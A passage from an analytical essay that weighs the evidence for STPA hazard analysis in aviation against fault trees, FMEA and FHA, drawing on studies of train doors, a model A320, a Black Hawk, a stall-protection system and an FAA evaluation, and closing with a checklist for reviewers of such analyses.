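| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first share "recall" and calculate it by dividing the number of requirements from one method by the total from all three. The three averages add up to 100 percent, which can happen only if no two methods produced the same requirement or if the total counts shared requirements more than once. The second explanation seems more likely, since all three groups examined the same train doors. Either way, the figure measures how long each method's list is relative to the others. The experiment had no independent list of correct requirements, so it can't show how many were important or correct.

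STPA took 32 percent longer than FTA but produced 92 percent more requirements. Compared with FMEA, it took 23 percent longer and produced 36 percent more. STPA therefore produced the most requirements per minute, although the paper, which measures efficiency by time alone, calls it the least efficient method. The differences between STPA and the other two methods are statistically significant, but each average comes from only three group reports, all by beginners. The researchers also had some interest in STPA, since one of the three people who piloted the experiment was developing a software tool for it in the same research group.

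### Comparisons on real aircraft systems

McCafferty and Bumgardner, who analysed the remotely piloted model of an A320, had no part in developing STPA. They set out to compare it with test hazard analysis, the traditional process in which flight testers fill in a worksheet for each hazard of a test. They needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable with STPA, and the analysis then took "significantly more" time than the traditional one would have. They do not report how many hours the analysis took or compare the two lists of hazards, so their view that STPA is likely to identify more risks is a judgement, though they did the extra work themselves.

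Their best evidence concerns what the team learned about the aircraft. The team drew the "Datalink Management Unit" as a controller until the design engineers explained that it was only a network switch. Everyone also insisted that a roll command did not move the flaps. The engineer who had programmed the controller then acknowledged that the code contained such a command but that someone had disabled it, which is worth knowing before anyone edits the software. But any exercise that makes testers and designers explain the system to each other might have revealed it.

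In *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (2016), Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, including Leveson, examined only the cockpit warnings for the electrical system and flight controls of the UH-60MU, an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. They identified 126 unsafe control actions and compared their results with the safety assessment by Sikorsky, the manufacturer. They report that their analysis included every hazard in Sikorsky's assessment of those two subsystems and "many more", but they do not give the number of additional hazards.

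The examples are more convincing than this general claim. If the helicopter loses a generator, it needs its auxiliary power unit to keep ice off the rotor blades. Sikorsky's assessment listed chafing that could stop the unit from starting. Abrecht and colleagues added a case in which the unit works, but the crew acknowledges the generator warning while there is no ice and later flies into icing conditions without having switched the unit on. They also noticed that the manuals tell a crew on battery power to disconnect unnecessary equipment but don't list which items use the most electricity.

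Sikorsky's assessment concentrated on failures, so people at the company who designed the cockpit or planned the training may have considered these cases even though the assessment omits them. Abrecht and colleagues also do not report whether they finished their own analysis before reading Sikorsky's. If they read Sikorsky's first, it is not surprising that they found everything in it.

The most recent comparison, and the weakest, is *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems* (Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi, 2026), published by INCOSE. It applied three methods to a system developed in India that shakes the pilot's control column when the aircraft is close to a stall and pushes the column forward if the pilot does not respond. A functional hazard assessment (FHA), which lists the ways a function can fail and rates their severity, produced eight failure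 conditions. Fault trees produced 12 minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. STPA produced 31 unsafe control actions, nine of which did not appear in either of the other analyses.

These totals count different things, because one failure condition can correspond to several unsafe control actions. The nine new findings are also doubtful. Nanda and colleagues highlight two of them. In one, the column pusher acts late when sensor signals drop out intermittently. In the other, the system gives no warning of a wrong angle of attack during extreme manoeuvres. None of the 31 entries mentions the pusher, and the FHA results already include "unannunciated AoA error" (a wrong angle of attack without a warning), rated "catastrophic". The same team carried out all three analyses and scored them itself, giving STPA 24 points out of 30, FTA 23 and FHA 19.

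### The aviation authorities' evaluation

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a larger study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from EASA, ICAO, NASA and Brazil's civil aviation agency. More than 80 percent of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

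The participants learned STPA and applied it, in groups and individually, to real systems that had already been through the standard safety processes. They first compared their results with the accepted findings for those systems. They then saw the safety events and vulnerabilities that had been discovered in service, which neither they nor the original teams had known about. This is a much better test than comparing the lengths of two lists, because it checks both methods against what went wrong in service.

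Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws that the original teams had overlooked, but they do not report how many flaws there were, how many participants found each one, or how many of the predicted problems were false alarms. No second group repeated the conventional analysis for comparison, so some of the benefit may have come from a fresh look at the system.

The other results are opinions. All the participants thought STPA was better at exposing assumptions about people and automation. Most believed it would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. Two of those airliners crashed after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty angle-of-attack reading. Hindsight may have influenced the participants' answers, because they already knew about the flaw, and some of those who answered had missed part of the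 discussion of the accidents.

Both authors had an interest in the outcome, since Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* and Van Houdt was one of the FAA sponsors. The participants spoke for themselves, not their agencies, and the study did not include a full certification project. About 70 staff had given similar opinions in the FAA's earlier training classes, though one of them was "not sure how an oversight org would use directly".

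The strongest evidence in the report is a 2014 study at Rolls-Royce that applied STPA to an engine control system that had already passed its reviews and flown for two years. The analysis found a catastrophic scenario that the standard processes had missed, along with 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Other aircraft received systems with the same purpose developed without STPA, and on two later occasions such a system shut down both engines in operation. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the causes were the ones STPA had identified years before, and that the changes made after the second event matched the study's recommendations.

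Because the analysis came before the events, hindsight can't explain the result. However, Thomas himself judges how closely the events match the predictions, and he selected the case from a large literature. STPAs that find nothing new or predict accidents that never happen are less likely to be published.

### Can anyone show that an analysis is complete?

The most common criticism of STPA is that nobody can prove an analysis complete. Abrecht and colleagues argue that software can generate every possible unsafe control action from the control structure, leaving people to decide which are hazardous, and that this step can then be proved complete. But STPA still has a weakness similar to that of fault trees, because the software can only work with the commands in the control structure, and analysts must still think of contexts such as the position of the Predator's lever.

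A reviewer can at least estimate what is missing by asking two teams to analyse the same part of the system separately. If the first finds n₁ unsafe control actions, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose one team finds 40 items and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten are still missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every item is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the obvious items and miss the obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher.

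### Probabilities where certification asks for them

Certification guidance typically calls for a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition and below 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one. STPA doesn't provide these figures. Abrecht and colleagues defend this by arguing that assigning probabilities to software and human decisions makes no technical sense. That is a good reason not to invent a probability for a pilot's misunderstanding, but engineers can measure how often electric motors fail, and they need those rates to decide whether one motor is enough.

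Nanda and colleagues propose a sensible solution, even though their own STPA is poor. They use FHA to rate severity, fault trees to calculate the probability of hardware failures, and STPA to derive constraints on the software. Links between the three sets of results let a reviewer follow a hazard from one to the next.

Their fault tree also shows how much a probability depends on the analyst's reasoning. In their example, stall protection fails if the angle-of-attack sensor and the pusher's actuator both fail. They list failure rates of 10⁻⁴ for the sensor and 3.45 × 10⁻⁷ for the motor. If these are rates per flight hour and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail during a one-hour flight is

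10⁻⁴ × 3.45 × 10⁻⁷ = 3.45 × 10⁻¹¹,

which easily meets even the catastrophic target. But a pusher whose only motor has failed cannot push, whatever the sensor reports. Unless the aircraft has a second motor, the probability of losing the pusher is at least 3.45 × 10⁻⁷. That is ten thousand times higher and misses the target for a hazardous condition.

Testing could not settle the matter for a catastrophic condition either. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about three billion flight hours without the failure.

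*A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a thesis supervised by Leveson, proposes an alternative to the US military's risk matrix, which plots severity against probability. It replaces probability with a rating of how effective the mitigation is, distinguishing between changes to the design, detection followed by a response, and training or procedures. Engineers can judge this more easily than the likelihood of a software flaw. However, an effective mitigation does not always mean a low risk. If a problem arises 100 times a year and the mitigation stops 99 percent of cases, one case a year still gets through. If another arises once in ten years and its mitigation works half the time, one case gets through every 20 years. Ranking the two by mitigation alone would make the first look safer.

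### Skill, volume and cost

Thomas and Van Houdt state that an STPA team typically needs a qualified facilitator, a role that usually takes years of experience on large projects, and that success is limited without one. Most methods work better when experts use them, but this requirement means defenders of STPA can attribute any poor result to the team, which makes the method hard to test.

The evidence on how much skill matters is mixed. Students with two hours of training produced more with STPA than with the other methods, although nobody checked the quality. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, made basic mistakes. In a later test of consistency, people with standard STPA training analysed the Rolls-Royce system and consistently found the flaws. Thomas and Van Houdt do not say how many people took part or how often they succeeded.

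STPA also produces a lot of material. Abrecht and colleagues wrote causal scenarios for all 126 unsafe control actions they identified, which covered only two subsystems of a helicopter that has more than 200 warnings, cautions and advisories. They argue that STPA limits the work by starting from a few serious losses, so analysts don't have to examine every component failure. This helps keep trivial failures out of the analysis, but a complex aircraft can still have thousands of ways to reach a serious loss. Teams then have to rank the results, which raises the problems described earlier.

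Findings differ on whether STPA saves time or money. The students and the A320 team both needed more time for STPA than for the alternatives, but participants in the FAA's evaluation saw an opportunity to reduce costs. Thomas and Van Houdt also cite a Beihang University project on a novel remotely piloted aircraft, which found STPA cheaper than the standard processes. These findings may be compatible, since an analysis that takes longer can still save money if it prevents a late redesign. Testing this would require recording the hours spent on each method and the cost of the design changes that followed, which none of the three aircraft comparisons did.

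### STPA in certification

An applicant for certification can use STPA, but as of 2024 could not count on the FAA knowing how to review the result. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the agency had no guidance for preparing a submission based on STPA, its internal review criteria were not specific enough, and its staff lacked practical experience. The participants recommended pilot projects, guidance and more training, and some wanted regulators to require STPA results. One wanted ASTM, a standards body, to finish and release a standard on STPA.

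They also said that when a manufacturer finds a new problem using STPA, it has little reason to tell the regulator, because disclosing the problem may delay certification and draw attention to an issue that would otherwise have escaped scrutiny. Companies may therefore use STPA privately and submit only the conventional analysis. If so, regulators will gain experience with the method slowly.

The conventional process for civil aircraft follows ARP 4761, a guideline from the standards organisation SAE. Abrecht and colleagues summarise an earlier comparison, which Leveson and Thomas helped to write, between STPA and the version of ARP 4761 then in use. That version treated pilots mainly as people who mitigate equipment failures. It left software out of the numerical analysis and relied on a separate standard, DO-178, to ensure that software was developed carefully. Careful development helps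 programmers meet their requirements, but it does not ensure that the requirements are safe. STPA is most useful for filling this gap, and its constraints can go directly into the software requirements. An applicant for certification would still need the severity ratings and failure probabilities from the conventional process.

Official bodies have used or approved STPA in some cases. Embraer received approval to use it as an alternative means of complying with DO-326A, a standard for protecting aircraft systems against deliberate interference. EASA has used STPA in aviation projects and in writing rules. The US military has approved it as part of a safety programme under MIL-STD-882, the standard for system safety. Abrecht and colleagues claim that STPA supports all eight elements of the standard's process, though it supports the one that requires a risk assessment only indirectly.

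For an aircraft with a learned agent, the applicant would also need separate evidence about the agent's training and policy, of the kind EASA's planned guidance on learning assurance calls for.

### What a reviewer can check

Length is a poor measure of an analysis's quality. Software can create an entry for every command and every type of unsafe control action in seconds, and a language model can make each entry read well. The following checks concern the content, and a reviewer can do most of them without being an expert on the aircraft. Many of the examples come from the stall protection study by Nanda and colleagues, who deserve credit for publishing their full tables.

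1. **Do the hazards describe the whole system?** The stall study lists "engine malfunction" and "malfunction in sensor". Analysts who start from broken parts will tend to find more broken parts.

2. **Does each hazard lead to its worst loss?** The study links an inaccurate angle of attack only to loss of directional capability. After the 737 MAX, it should be obvious that people can die as well.

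3. **Is every control action a command?** "Interaction between actuator and sensor" has no sender and no order. Nobody can sensibly ask whether it came too late.

4. **Does each unsafe control action have a context?** One entry in the study consists of "adjust control surfaces to maintain stability" and the code for "not provided". It does not specify when the adjustment is necessary, so a programmer can't use it.

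5. **Are any of the four types missing?** For the commands that override the pilot or move the control surfaces, the study considers absence, wrong timing and wrong duration. It has no entry for giving either command when it is not needed. Pushing the nose down when the aircraft is not stalling is one of the most obvious dangers of such a system. An empty cell is acceptable only if the analysts explain why.

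6. **Are there duplicates?** Three entries about adjusting the control surfaces appear twice, with the same hazard and slightly different constraints. Without them, the total falls from 31 to 28. Repetition also suggests that nobody read the finished table from beginning to end.

7. **Do the numbers have a source?** The study requires the control surfaces to respond within 50 milliseconds and a signal path to be available 99.999 percent of the time. A reviewer should ask for the calculation or test behind each figure.

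8. **Do some scenarios occur without a failure?** If every cause is a broken component, the team has probably done an FMEA under another name. If component failures are absent, another analysis must cover them. McCafferty and Bumgardner left them out because such an analysis already existed, and recorded that decision.

9. **Do the remedies go beyond telling people to be careful?** Nothing displayed the position of the model A320's throttle lever during automatic flight, so the team told the crew to note the position and keep away from the lever. This was reasonable for a finished design. If the design were still open, a reviewer should ask for an indicator.

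10. **Did the analysis change as the team learned more?** McCafferty and Bumgardner redrew their control structure several times and added two hazards after the first pass. A team that can't show any revisions may have filled in the steps once and never gone back.

11. **Does it contain an accident the analysts did not have in mind?** The reviewer can choose a real event involving a similar aircraft, as in the FAA's evaluation, and look for it in the results. For a drone with two control consoles, the Nogales accident would be a good choice. If the analysis has no scenario in which a lever is in the wrong position when a console takes over, the reviewer can work back through the steps to find where it was lost. A missing console points to the control structure, and a missing lever position to the contexts. The same omission has probably affected other commands too.
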